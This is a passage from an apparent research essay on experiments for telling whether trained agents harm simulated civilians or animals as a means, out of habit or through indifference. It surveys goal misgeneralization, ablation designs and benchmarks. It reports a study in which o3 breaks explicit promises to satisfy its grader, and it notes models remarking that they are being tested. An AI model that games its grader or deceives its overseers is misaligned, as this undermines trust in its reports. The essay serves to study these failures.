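The predictions for the five agents in the worked game assume that each finds the best route in every changed world. Ward and colleagues call such an adaptable agent a policy oracle, a function $\Gamma$ that takes a version of the world and returns the policy the agent would follow there. If $M$ is the original battle and $M'$ is the same battle with one feature changed, the causal test compares $\Gamma(M)$ with $\Gamma(M')$. An oracle is robustly optimal if the policy it returns earns the highest expected utility after every possible change.

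A trained neural network is usually only $\Gamma(M)$, the policy for the world $M$ it was trained in. Moving the network into $M'$ does not turn it into $\Gamma(M')$. It will adapt only to differences it can observe, and usually only if its training included similar ones.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat is one of its borderline cases. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so it counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, the paper counts the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

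A pre-policy intervention changes the world before the agent settles on a policy, so the policy can take the change into account. A post-policy intervention changes it afterwards, and the policy stays the same even if it no longer makes sense. In one example, a mouse learns that the cheese is usually in the square to its right. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left in every trial, the mouse can learn to go left. If the experimenter moves it in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse still goes right.

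The same difference matters for the coercive agent, which strikes only to create the diversion. Suppose an experimenter freezes its policy and rewrites the defenders' orders so that nobody leaves the bridge. The agent cannot observe those orders, so the changed battle looks the same as the original when it chooses a road. It makes the same choice and scores 3 points less than it would have by taking the detour. An experimenter who concluded that the garrison's reaction had never mattered would mistake this agent for an indifferent one. An agent retrained in the changed world should take the detour.

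There are four ways to run the test, each suited to a different question. The last column gives predictions for the coercive agent because nobody seems to have tried these methods in simulated combat with civilians.

| Procedure | Question | Coercive agent when the garrison stops reacting |
|---|---|---|
| Test the frozen policy | What does this network do now? | Keeps striking |
| Fine-tune it briefly | How fast does the habit fade? | Strikes at first, then less often |
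| Retrain from scratch | What do this world and this algorithm produce? | Takes the detour |
| Train on many versions of the world with the feature visible, then vary it | Does an agent that has met both conditions treat them differently? | Strikes only if the garrison will react |

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

The best-known tests of frozen policies in changed worlds used CoinRun, the game that Ward and colleagues later analysed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels. An agent started at the left, dodged enemies and obstacles, and earned points only by reaching a coin, which was worth 10. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so running right and looking for the coin would have earned the same reward.

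The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the hazards but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though the reward in training was correct.

A failure of skill looks different. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) flipped the image that an agent in another game received, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Experimenters need to check for such failures in simulated battles too. If a column stops attacking the market after an ablation but also fails to find the bridge, the ablation has probably just made it less capable.

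An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be because the standard agent avoided monsters and lava better. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment with a different training algorithm and added a control in which the coin was invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it was probably hitting coins by accident.

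It is harder to tell whether the agent had instead learned to run right or to run to the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to run right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

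### When a means becomes a habit

The coercive agent strikes as a means to an end, and two other experiments resemble its situation more closely. In one by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

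Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. Shields earned nothing, but a shielded agent destroyed any monster that hit it. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, agents often destroyed all the monsters, and the agent trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen boards without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

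Casualties are valuable to the coercive agent, as shields were to the agent here, only while an opponent behaves in a certain way. The shield agent could see the whole board and that it had no monsters, yet it still collected more shields than it should have, so making a change visible may not be enough to break a habit. It did collect fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have. In a battle, a habit of this kind might show up as a modest drop in the rate of striking.

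Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe its reward. A column with a frozen policy might likewise continue through the market after the first casualties, even if it could see that the garrison was not moving.

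### Why persistence is weak evidence of indifference

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that when the opponent's stake disappears, 95% of frozen indifferent agents keep striking, and 90% of frozen coercive agents also keep striking because they cannot see the change. If the two kinds of agent seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing an agent persist raises the probability that it is indifferent from 50% to only about 51%. If the coercive agents could see the change and had trained on similar battles, perhaps only 10% of them would persist. The same observation would then raise the probability of indifference to about 90%.

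A frozen policy that stops striking is more informative than one that continues. If its other skills are intact and the experimenter has matched the random draws, its choice depends in some way on the feature that changed. The frozen test is also the right one for somebody about to use the network without retraining it. They need to know whether this column will attack the market in a town where the deaths gain it nothing, and an attack made out of habit is as dangerous as a planned one.

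Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer cannot always predict what an agent will do after a change to its environment, even if the agent understands its training world accurately and maximizes its expected utility. They imagine a medical AI choosing between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the training data, treatment B scores 0.6 on average and treatment A scores 0.4. A second drug then fixes the patients' blood pressure. Under one internal model that fits the training data perfectly, B now scores 0.8 and A scores 0.2, but under another that fits equally well, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.4. An observer who has seen only the training data cannot tell which model the AI is using, and so can't predict its choice.

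Roughly, their result makes choices easier to rule out when the condition the experimenter imposes was already common in training. A test of the garrison's reaction with a frozen policy should therefore be easier to interpret if soldiers often stayed on the bridge during training.

### Brief fine-tuning

For the fine-tuning test, the experimenter takes a copy of the trained network, trains it further for a limited number of battles in the changed world, and measures how often it strikes during that training. A second copy, the control, gets the same amount of extra training in the original world. In the changed world, the coercive agent earns 3 points less from the market road than from the detour, so training should gradually shift it to the detour. But it has to try the detour first, which may take a long time if the policy has almost stopped exploring.

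The speed of the shift depends on more than the agent's original reason for striking. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a learner that counts how often each of two actions has brought a reward. The amount of contrary experience needed to reverse a pattern grows in proportion to how deeply the learner has learned it, though a learner with limited memory reverses sooner. If an agent is slow to stop striking, this may therefore only show that it trained for a long time.

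The learning algorithm also matters, because the same habit could look much more persistent under one algorithm than another. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared how several algorithms performed when their environment changed. When the sign of the reward flipped, Disco and A2C both finished with normalized scores close to 1. When the observations were reversed instead, Disco reached 0.992 and A2C only 0.326.

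A habit may also persist because it doesn't lower the agent's reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy that chose from a fixed list of actions, some of which had an extra trait. Traits became more common when they went along with higher reward and rarer when they went along with lower reward. If the market road and the detour were equally good once the garrison stopped reacting, reward would not push the agent toward either route, and the strikes might continue indefinitely. Making the detour slightly better restores the pressure to change.

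Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse before making it better. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) studied policies trained on recorded data and then fine-tuned by acting in the environment. With many algorithms, performance fell at first or hardly improved. In the combat test, an experimenter could mistake the initial fall for the end of a habit, or the lack of progress for indifference. The experimenter should therefore track how often the agent wins as well as how often it strikes, and compare both rates with the control copy's.

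An agent can keep preferences from earlier training even after successful fine-tuning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze and then another, with 3 million steps on each, and trained 12 more on a single shape. They then had every agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, most of them new to the agent. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal did not have. When the two goals shared a colour or shape, swapping the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. A fine-tuned column that has switched to the ring road might therefore still favour crowded streets in another town.

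### Retraining from scratch

Retraining starts with a new network, so nothing learned in the original world carries over. The experimenter changes only the feature under test and keeps the reward, the algorithm and the amount of training the same. The experimenter then compares the resulting agents with new agents trained in the original world, using several training runs in each world because results vary by chance. Researchers used this approach in Gathering, a game in which agents compete for apples, by training new agents at different levels of scarcity.

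Retraining comes closest to computing $\Gamma(M')$, because the training process can respond to the change. It is also most useful to a designer who plans to train more agents. If agents stop learning to strike once the defenders have separate medical teams, adding those teams fixes the problem for future agents trained by this method in this world.

Retraining can also help distinguish harm that training rewards directly from harm that is a means to some other reward. Kenton and colleagues propose a general test for whether an agent values something in itself. The experimenter cuts off all of that thing's later effects, changes how it comes about, and checks whether the agent still adapts. In the battle, this would mean disabling the mines and the garrison's reaction, then training some agents with the crowd in the market and others with the crowd on the ring road. Agents whose score includes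 a large enough reward for deaths should follow the crowd. The rest should choose the better road wherever the crowd is, as long as the crowd doesn't slow them down.

However, retraining does not reveal why the original network struck. Imagine three networks trained in the original town:

- A garrison-watcher attacks the market when it sees soldiers on the bridge whom the casualties could draw away.
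- A crowd-seeker heads for any crowd, because in training crowds led to victories.
- A route-repeater takes the same streets whatever is on them.

All three networks strike in every training battle and earn the same reward. If the experimenter retrains from scratch with a garrison that never reacts, the new agents take the detour, whichever network they replace. This result shows that the algorithm needed the garrison's reaction to learn the strike, but it cannot show which of the three networks the experimenter started with.

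Tests of the original network can distinguish a garrison-watcher, a crowd-seeker and a route-repeater. The experimenter could empty the bridge before the column chooses its road, and in other runs move the crowd to the ring road. The garrison-watcher should stop attacking the market when the bridge is empty, the crowd-seeker should follow the crowd to the ring road, and the route-repeater should do neither. These predictions assume the networks can handle the new scenes competently.

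A retrained agent that still strikes is also hard to interpret. For one agent in the worked game, the cleared mines and the diversion are each reason enough to strike. If the diversion is removed, a new agent should learn to strike for the mines alone, even if the original network depended on the diversion.

### Training on many versions of the world

In the last procedure, the experimenter tries to train a single network to behave like a policy oracle. The training battles include some in which the garrison reacts to casualties and some in which it doesn't, with a visible sign that tells the network which kind it is in. For example, ambulances parked beside the bridge could mean that the defenders have separate medical teams, so the soldiers will stay. After training, the experimenter freezes the network and runs matched battles with and without the ambulances. A coercive agent should strike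 only when the ambulances are absent, while an indifferent agent should strike in both cases because the market road is 4 points better for it either way.

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each CoinRun training level, and their agent then found it anywhere in the test levels. Training in mazes required more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a small region of the upper right corner, their agent still relied on location, and it stopped doing so only once the region was quite large.

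Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute must be for an agent to learn the intended one. In a game where cheese usually lay in the corner of a maze, and in a version of keys and chests, ordinary training produced the intended goal only when about 10% of levels separated the two. In a third game, 1% was enough. They also proved that if such levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still score within any fixed margin of the best.

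In the worked game, if the garrison ignores casualties in 1% of battles, an agent that always strikes loses 3 points in each of them, or 0.03 points per battle on average. Training could easily stop before correcting such a small loss. At 10%, the average loss is 0.3 points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, these methods produced the intended goal when only 1% of levels were revealing.

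An agent trained this way may still respond to the sign rather than to what it stands for. The experimenter can test this by parking ambulances beside a garrison that will react anyway. The features should also vary independently in training, so that ambulances don't always come with, say, a faster detour. The experimenter may also want to hold back some combinations for the final test, to check that the agent can handle ones it has never seen.

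The main limitation of retraining is that it produces a new agent. Training on varied CoinRun levels changed what the agents learned to pursue, so the results could not show what an agent trained on the standard levels was pursuing. Similarly, a network trained on battles with and without a reactive garrison might learn to track the garrison, even if the original network had only learned a route.

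With a language model, researchers can instead change what it believes about the world. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the CoinRun agent as an example of the right behaviour for the wrong reason. They fine-tuned copies of versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, on invented documents. One set of documents implied that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set implied the opposite. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

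A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so further training had made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded. Both sets of documents lowered the earlier version's rate well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Højmark and colleagues could separate this side effect from the effect of the belief because they compared two altered copies with each other. If they had compared one altered copy with the original, they might have mistaken the side effect for a response to the grader.

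## Removing civilians, replacing them with objects, and making it free to spare them

If an experimenter removes the civilians from a simulated market, the death count falls to zero for every agent, including one that still fires into the same stalls from the same road. The experimenter therefore needs a measure that means the same thing with and without civilians.

One option is to keep the civilians as ghosts. The simulator still calculates where each civilian would stand and run, but the agent can't see them, they don't block vehicles or bullets, and the garrison doesn't react to them. The experimenter then counts the shots and vehicles that would have hit them. Ghosts should flee from gunfire as visible civilians do, because positions copied from an earlier battle become unrealistic once the column behaves differently. The experimenter must also count hits the same way in the original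 battles, because ghost hits and recorded deaths are different measures.

Simpler measures are available too, and each has its own weakness:

| Measure | What it records | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Shots into civilian positions | Fire that hits, or would have hit, someone | Defenders may be standing in the same places |
| Route choice | How often the column takes the market road | It ignores whether the column fires on the way |
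| Weapon choice | How often the agent uses explosives when a precise weapon would do | Range and remaining ammunition |
| Time near the market | Minutes spent within a set distance | Long battles leave more time everywhere |

Roboticists have used route choice in this way. *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022) tested a trained robot after removing the human, the furniture or both from a room, to learn which the robot used to find its way. Without the furniture, the robot either kept to the style of route its user preferred or took a shorter path on the other side of the approaching person.

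Mongabay's *Drivers in Brazil will intentionally run down small animals* (2014) describes a study that suggests a finer measure. Researchers put fake snakes and plastic bottles on a road and counted a hit as intentional only if the vehicle left its natural path in the lane and moved toward the object. An experimenter could similarly record the column's usual track through an empty market, then add civilians and look for turns toward them. An indifferent column would kill people on its usual track but would have no reason to leave it to reach others.

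The experimenter has to report the win rate alongside whichever measure is used. *Robot Navigation with Entity-Based Collision Avoidance using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, 2024) compared ways of training a delivery robot to move among adults, children, cyclists and obstacles. The robot trained with the safest method collided in only 0.9% of test episodes, but it never reached its destination.

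### Four ways to take the victims away

The experimenter can leave the market empty, fill it with moving dummies, make the civilians invulnerable, or disguise them as objects. In the table, the agent can adapt to the change, and the dummies and invulnerable civilians still run from gunfire and set off the mines.

| Variant | If the agent behaves as before | If the harmful behaviour stops or falls |
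|---|---|---|
| Empty market | The road is reason enough, though the agent may also gain from harm | The agent needed the crowd, as a means or for the sake of the harm |
| Moving dummies | The road or the cleared mines are reason enough, or the agent values hitting dummies too | The garrison's reaction mattered, or the agent valued harm to people |
| Invulnerable civilians | The road or the cleared mines are reason enough | Casualties mattered, through the garrison or in themselves |
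| Disguised civilians | The agent was not picking out people | The agent was picking out people, for a reason still unknown |

Emptying the market is the simplest change to program, but it removes more than the harm. A crowd blocks roads, hides defenders and absorbs bullets. It can also endanger the agent. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) trained a robot that shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned a point for every step it survived, up to 500. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The cat left the grid if it was harmed, and the episode ended if the robot was.

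Bussmann and colleagues note that robots trained only for their own reward harmed the cat more often, and that this removed the only danger in the grid and made survival easier. By the definitions used here, the robot had an instrumental incentive to harm the cat, although they present the harm as a side effect. Removing the cat would not reveal this incentive, because it would also remove the danger and leave the robot with nothing to do. A better test would keep the cat but make it unable to hurt the robot. If collisions then dropped to the rate expected from two agents wandering about, the robot had been attacking the cat to protect itself.

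Dummies avoid much of this trouble, provided they take up the same space and move in the same way as the civilians they replace. *DPed-VLN* (2026), a test of robots that follow spoken-style directions among pedestrians, compared moving pedestrians with ones frozen at their starting points. Movement sharply increased collisions for general-purpose vision and language models that had no training on the task. A robot trained among frozen pedestrians also did worse among moving ones. Replacing a fleeing crowd with a row of mannequins could therefore reduce hits simply because mannequins are easier to avoid.

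The choice of object can change the conclusion. In the Brazilian study, drivers deliberately ran over 42 fake snakes and 31 plastic bottles, and the researchers found no real difference between the two. Without the bottles, the result would have looked like hostility to snakes. *Incidence of intentional vehicle-reptile collisions on Long Point causeway* (Ashley, Koloski and Petrie, 2006) likewise tested a disposable cup and a grease mark alongside a decoy turtle and a decoy snake. Drivers elsewhere do seem to single out snakes. *Road ecology of a Chihuahuan Desert snake community* cites several studies in which drivers targeted them more than random objects. A simulated column that turns aside to hit dummies as often as people probably has a reason to hit anything in the road. It may have learned to do so from a training score that rewarded every target destroyed.

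Replacing people with objects also helps show whether a model's restraint is specific to people. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave language models business dilemmas in which one option met the company's goal but harmed people. In a matched set of dilemmas, the same kind of option damaged only inexpensive, replaceable things such as furniture. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people in 96% of cases, but it protected the objects nearly as often, choosing the company's goal in only 13% of those cases. GPT-4o avoided harming people in only 44% of cases and accepted damage to objects in 97%, so it showed much less restraint overall, but a larger share of its restraint was specific to people. Sonnet 4 may also have registered the furniture cases as unusual, since at least 15% of its answers to them mentioned being tested, compared with 2% in the cases about people.

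Invulnerable civilians are useful because they look exactly like ordinary ones until somebody shoots at them, so the agent faces the same scene when it chooses its road. But a frozen policy will open fire as before, regardless of why it fires, so the experimenter has to retrain it or look at what it does after the first shots have no effect. The programmer also has to decide how bullets and civilians behave. If bullets pass through an invulnerable civilian, the crowd no longer shields the defenders behind it. If the civilians stop running because they have nothing to fear, the mines stay in place, and both the obstacle-clearing agent and the coercive one lose their reason to strike.

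This variant is useful alongside the apparent-death test, in which civilians fall, look dead to both sides and get up later. In both tests, civilians set off mines but none really die, so an agent has no real deaths to value. The tests differ only in whether the garrison sees apparent casualties. An agent that strikes when civilians appear to die, but takes the detour when they are visibly unhurt, must be relying on the garrison's reaction.

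The experimenter disguises the civilians by giving the agent the same code for a person as for an object such as a handcart. The people are still present and can still be harmed. If the agent had been seeking them out, civilian casualties should fall and damage to handcarts should rise. If it had been using the code to spare them, civilian casualties should rise. An indifferent agent should behave the same as before. The experimenter has to mix people and handcarts across several streets, because the agent could identify the civilians by location if they were always in the market.

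Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky ran a version of this comparison with their delivery robot. They trained one model that received each object's type and one that did not, and included slow cyclists and large children so that size and speed would not reveal the type. The penalty for a collision ranged from 0.5 for an obstacle to 2 for a child. The robot reached its goal in 50.1% of tests with type information and 44.8% without it. With type information, it hit cyclists less often (0.2% against 0.4%) and obstacles more often (0.5% against 0.2%), as one would expect if it was accepting low-penalty collisions to avoid high-penalty ones. But collisions were so rare that these differences could easily be due to chance, and collisions with children were equally uncommon for both models.

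An agent that can tell people from objects might still not recognize that it is hurting them. Experimenters can ask a language model whether it recognizes the harm. Simhi and colleagues asked their models which option in each dilemma was more harmful, and every model picked the one that hurt people, including the models that usually chose that option when given the dilemma.

### The free-sparing test

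An indifferent agent can do a lot of damage for a tiny gain. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained an agent to build a box in a factory that has only one key, which a second agent also needs. If the first agent returns the key on its way out, it scores −25 and the second agent scores −33. If it keeps the key, it scores −24, but the second agent can't finish and scores −123. An indifferent agent therefore keeps the key, gaining 1 point while the other loses 90. It would return the key if it gave the other agent's score more than 1/90 of the weight it gives its own.

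The free-sparing test removes that 1 point. Harm that was only a side effect of saving the point should then stop, but harm should continue if the agent uses it as a means to an end or values it.

In the market battle, the experimenter would first have to measure how many points the agent loses by sparing civilians. They would empty the town, send the column down each road in matched battles, and compare the average scores. Emptying the town excludes any benefit from the harm itself. Comparing the lengths of the roads is not enough, since the shorter one may be more exposed. In the worked game, the market road is 4 points better for the indifferent agent. The experimenter would shorten the ring road until it scored slightly higher than the market road, and then put the civilians back.

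If an experimenter makes the roads exactly equal, an agent indifferent to civilians has no reason to prefer one over another. The experimenter should therefore measure how often the agent takes each road when the town is empty and compare those rates with the rates when the crowd is there.

Giving the detour a small lead is better, but agents make mistakes. A common way to describe a noisy choice between two options is

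$$P(\text{strike})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/\tau}}$$

where $A$ is the advantage of striking and $\tau$ is the amount of noise. With $\tau=1$, the indifferent agent strikes in 98% of the original battles, in 50% when the roads are equal, and still in 27% when the detour is 1 point better. The coercive agent, whose diversion is worth 7 points, strikes in more than 99% of battles with that same 1-point lead. The two agents are easy to tell apart by their rates, but an experimenter who expected indifferent harm to vanish would misread the 27%. With a 3-point lead, it falls to 5%.

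The detour's lead can also be too large. If the detour is 10 points better, even the coercive agent takes it, so every agent looks indifferent. Testing a range of leads avoids this problem by finding the point at which the agent is equally likely to strike or spare civilians. An indifferent agent switches when the two roads are equal. The coercive and obstacle-clearing agents switch only when the detour is 7 points better, and the directly rewarded agent when it is 5 points better. The switching point measures how much the agent gains from harm, but not where the gain comes from. An agent that gives weight to civilians' lives switches while the detour is still worse, because it will give up some points to spare them.

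The experimenter also needs to know that the test can detect an agent that harms for no outside gain. The obvious check is to train a column with a reward for every death and confirm that it keeps striking when sparing is free. *The Pain Axis* (2026) suggests another method, for language models. It gave Qwen 2.5 32B two buttons, one that deleted a user's photos and one that did nothing. The model normally never chose deletion. Adding a pattern associated with pain to its internal activity raised the rate to 75%, compared with 59% for a pattern associated with sadness and 13% for a random pattern.

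The same experiment shows why an agent should be able to spare civilians by taking an action, not only by doing nothing. When the alternative to deleting the photos was turning on a lamp, the pain pattern still produced 83% deletions, but the sadness pattern produced only 10%. Much of the apparent destructiveness under the sadness pattern may have been a preference for acting over doing nothing. A test in which a column can spare the market only by waiting outside town could confuse the two in the same way, so the column should have another road to take.

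### HarvestBench: tractors and animals

In the closest measured example of these tests, from September 2026, the agents drive tractors and the victims are animals. The example does not involve combat, and no enemy reacts to the deaths.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) puts language models in charge of two tractors harvesting corn. The model picks a crop, and an autopilot drives toward it along a route with obstacles. The tractor stops at each obstacle, and the model can drive over it, swerve around it for a stated amount of fuel, or leave the pasture altogether for more fuel. A fresh copy of the model makes each decision, with no memory of the earlier ones.

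The obstacles are rocks, hay bales and animals. Driving over a rock uses 10 units of fuel and dents the tractor, so the rocks test whether the model understands its options. The hay bales are the inert objects, and the tractor can flatten them without penalty. It can also flatten the 18 animals, half farmed and half wild, without penalty. About 22% of detours use no extra fuel, 73% use 2 extra units and the rest use 4 or more. The tractors carry enough fuel to bring in the whole crop without hitting anything.

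Nine models each played 30 shifts under each of two briefings. The moral briefing tells the crew that its score depends on crops delivered, teamwork and morality, with morality deliberately left undefined. The neutral briefing omits morality, and neither briefing mentions animals. The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the obstacle.

| Model | Animals, moral briefing | Hay bales, moral briefing | Animals, neutral briefing |
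|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | Not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 99% of the animals under the neutral briefing, but its step-by-step reasoning was effectively off in that run. The researchers left out Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite because they gave no answer in more than a fifth of encounters.

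No model hit more than about 1% of the rocks. Brazilek and colleagues conclude that every animal death was a choice, not an accident. The controls seem to support this, but it is less clear that the models always understood the harm. GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals in 712 encounters, all of them boars, and justified one of the killings by calling the boar "safe to pass", although the briefing had said only that the tractor would be safe.

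The models that spared animals more often also had more chances to kill them, because a driver who goes around a pig may meet it again on the next trip. Terra and Sol faced 24 to 30 decisions about animals per shift, while the models that killed most faced 5 or 6. When Brazilek and colleagues counted only the first meeting with each animal, no model's rate moved by more than 5.5 points. A combat experiment would have the same problem if a crowd survived the column's first pass, so it should report both harm per opportunity and total harm.

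### What harm on free detours shows

Some models drove over animals even when the detour was free. GPT-4o mini must have done so often, because it spared only 2 of the 164 animals it met under the moral briefing. If about a fifth of those detours were free, as in the game overall, it took almost none of the free ones.

Brazilek and colleagues point out that if fuel were the only reason for the deaths, none would occur on free detours. But this holds only if the driver puts at least some value on the animal. Such a driver should swerve whenever swerving is free, just as the agent with the factory key should return it if it loses nothing by doing so. A fully indifferent driver has no reason to prefer either option, and driving on is easier. Deaths on free detours are therefore evidence that the model gave the animal no weight, not that it was trying to kill it. The researchers also read the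 transcripts as showing nonchalance more than cruelty.

The hay bale results support that reading for the neutral briefing. Without the mention of morality, the models drove over at least 99% of the bales and nearly as many of the animals. But this comparison could hardly have revealed a preference for hitting animals, because the rate for bales was already so close to 100%. The autopilot also brought the tractor to each animal, so no driver could go out of its way to reach one.

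A detour that saved a little fuel would solve the first problem. Indifferent drivers would take it around bales and animals alike, so any driver that still ran over the animals would be easy to identify. HarvestBench has no such detours for animals. The models would probably respond to one, since they reliably swerved around rocks when swerving saved fuel.

A remaining incentive to kill might also explain a few of the deaths. An animal the tractor has killed never blocks the route again, which saves fuel or time on later trips. Claude Haiku 4.5 described some of its kills as clearing the path to the barn. The benefit is small, and a copy with no memory may not have thought of it, but a strict version of the test would remove this incentive by having a new animal appear in the same place.

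Brazilek and colleagues also raised the fuel needed to swerve from 1 to 8 units for six models under the moral briefing. Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 17% to 38.7%. Terra's rose by about 4 points, and it still spared about 95% of animals at 8 units. GPT-5 mini showed no clear response, and the other three models' rates ended higher but did not rise steadily. Across all the fuel levels, four of the six models responded to the change by more than chance would explain. The researchers stopped at 8 because driving over a rock uses 10 units, and if swerving had used more than that, driving over rocks would have become the sensible choice.

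Sonnet 5 still spared most of the animals at 8 units, so its switching point under the moral briefing is above 8, and Terra's must be higher still. Under the neutral briefing, nearly every model's switching point was below 2. A detour that saved fuel could have shown whether these points were at zero, as expected if the models were indifferent, or below zero, as expected if they gained something from the deaths.

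### Why sparing under a moral briefing does not reveal the motive

Adding morality to the score cut Terra's kill rate from 100% to 0.4%. This doesn't show that the briefing made the model care about animals, because a driver that wants a high morality score would spare them too. In the reasoning that Brazilek and colleagues quote, the models started from what a moral agent would do and then applied that to the animal. The researchers leave open whether the models were trying to score well or whether the word reminded them that consequences matter, since the same reasoning fits both explanations.

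Caution could also explain why a model spares animals. GPT-5.6 Sol spared 99% of the hay bales as well as 99% of the animals, and its output mentioned avoiding damage to the bales. As with Sonnet 4 and the furniture, a test using only living things would have made it seem considerate. Concern for the farmer's property may also have contributed. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points, and all killed more boars than pigs. However, some of the wild species are farm pests, which could also explain the gap.

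The moral briefing had no measurable effect on how much corn the models took from the neighbour's field. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the briefing works only where the game presents the harm as an explicit choice. If so, a language model commanding a column might spare a crowd when asked about it directly but shell the same crowd when the decision is implicit in a choice of route.

The restraint was also fragile. Turning off reasoning raised Haiku 4.5's kill rate under the moral briefing from 4.5% to 94.3%. Deleting four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mention animals, lowered Sonnet 5's rate from 18% to about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to about 4%. Gemini's rate was still only 4.8% with irrelevant text of the same length in place of those lines, which rules out prompt length as the cause.

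Brazilek and colleagues also tested whether the models had guessed that the game was about animals. Telling Sonnet 5 that it was under evaluation lowered its kill rate from 19% to 10%, but doing the same with Haiku 4.5 had no clear effect. Telling both models that the score included the treatment of animals lowered their kill rates to below 1%, so they probably had not already assumed that it did.

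A sharper test would vary whether sparing animals can improve the morality score. One briefing might say that morality covers only honesty toward the other drivers, and another that it covers only the treatment of animals. A driver that spares animals just to raise its score should spare them only under the second briefing. If it spares them under both, the score is not its only reason. Ruling out caution and respect for property would still require the tests with hay bales and wild animals.

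## Removing what harm gains: the agent's payoff and the opponent's stake

In HarvestBench, killing an animal gained the driver almost nothing, and nobody on the farm reacted to the deaths. In a battle, harming civilians can change who wins. Two ablations test whether an agent harms them for that advantage. The civilians stay in the market, as visible and as easy to hurt as before, and the experimenter changes only what hurting them achieves. To do this, the experimenter needs a list of the ways harming civilians could help the agent.

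### How harm can help an agent win

Harming civilians can benefit the agent even if the enemy doesn't react. If a crowd is blocking the road, the road clears when the people flee. A crowd also hides the defenders behind it and absorbs bullets, so scattering it gives the column a clear shot at them. In the worked game, fleeing civilians also set off mines.

Other gains depend on what the defenders do next. Soldiers may leave the bridge to carry out the wounded, or their commander may surrender it to stop the killing. Defenders may hold their fire because the column has parked among the stalls, using the people there as human shields. Or the garrison may get no warning of the column because the shopkeeper who would have telephoned is dead.

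A list like this could easily miss something. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) provides a way to check it. The paper uses influence diagrams with several decision-makers, each with its own utilities, and shows that four patterns of paths cover every situation in which an agent has reason to care about its choice. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012) describes the patterns informally. The examples here come from the market battle.

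| Pattern | How the action helps the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | It changes the agent's utility without passing through anyone else's decision | Fleeing civilians set off the mines |
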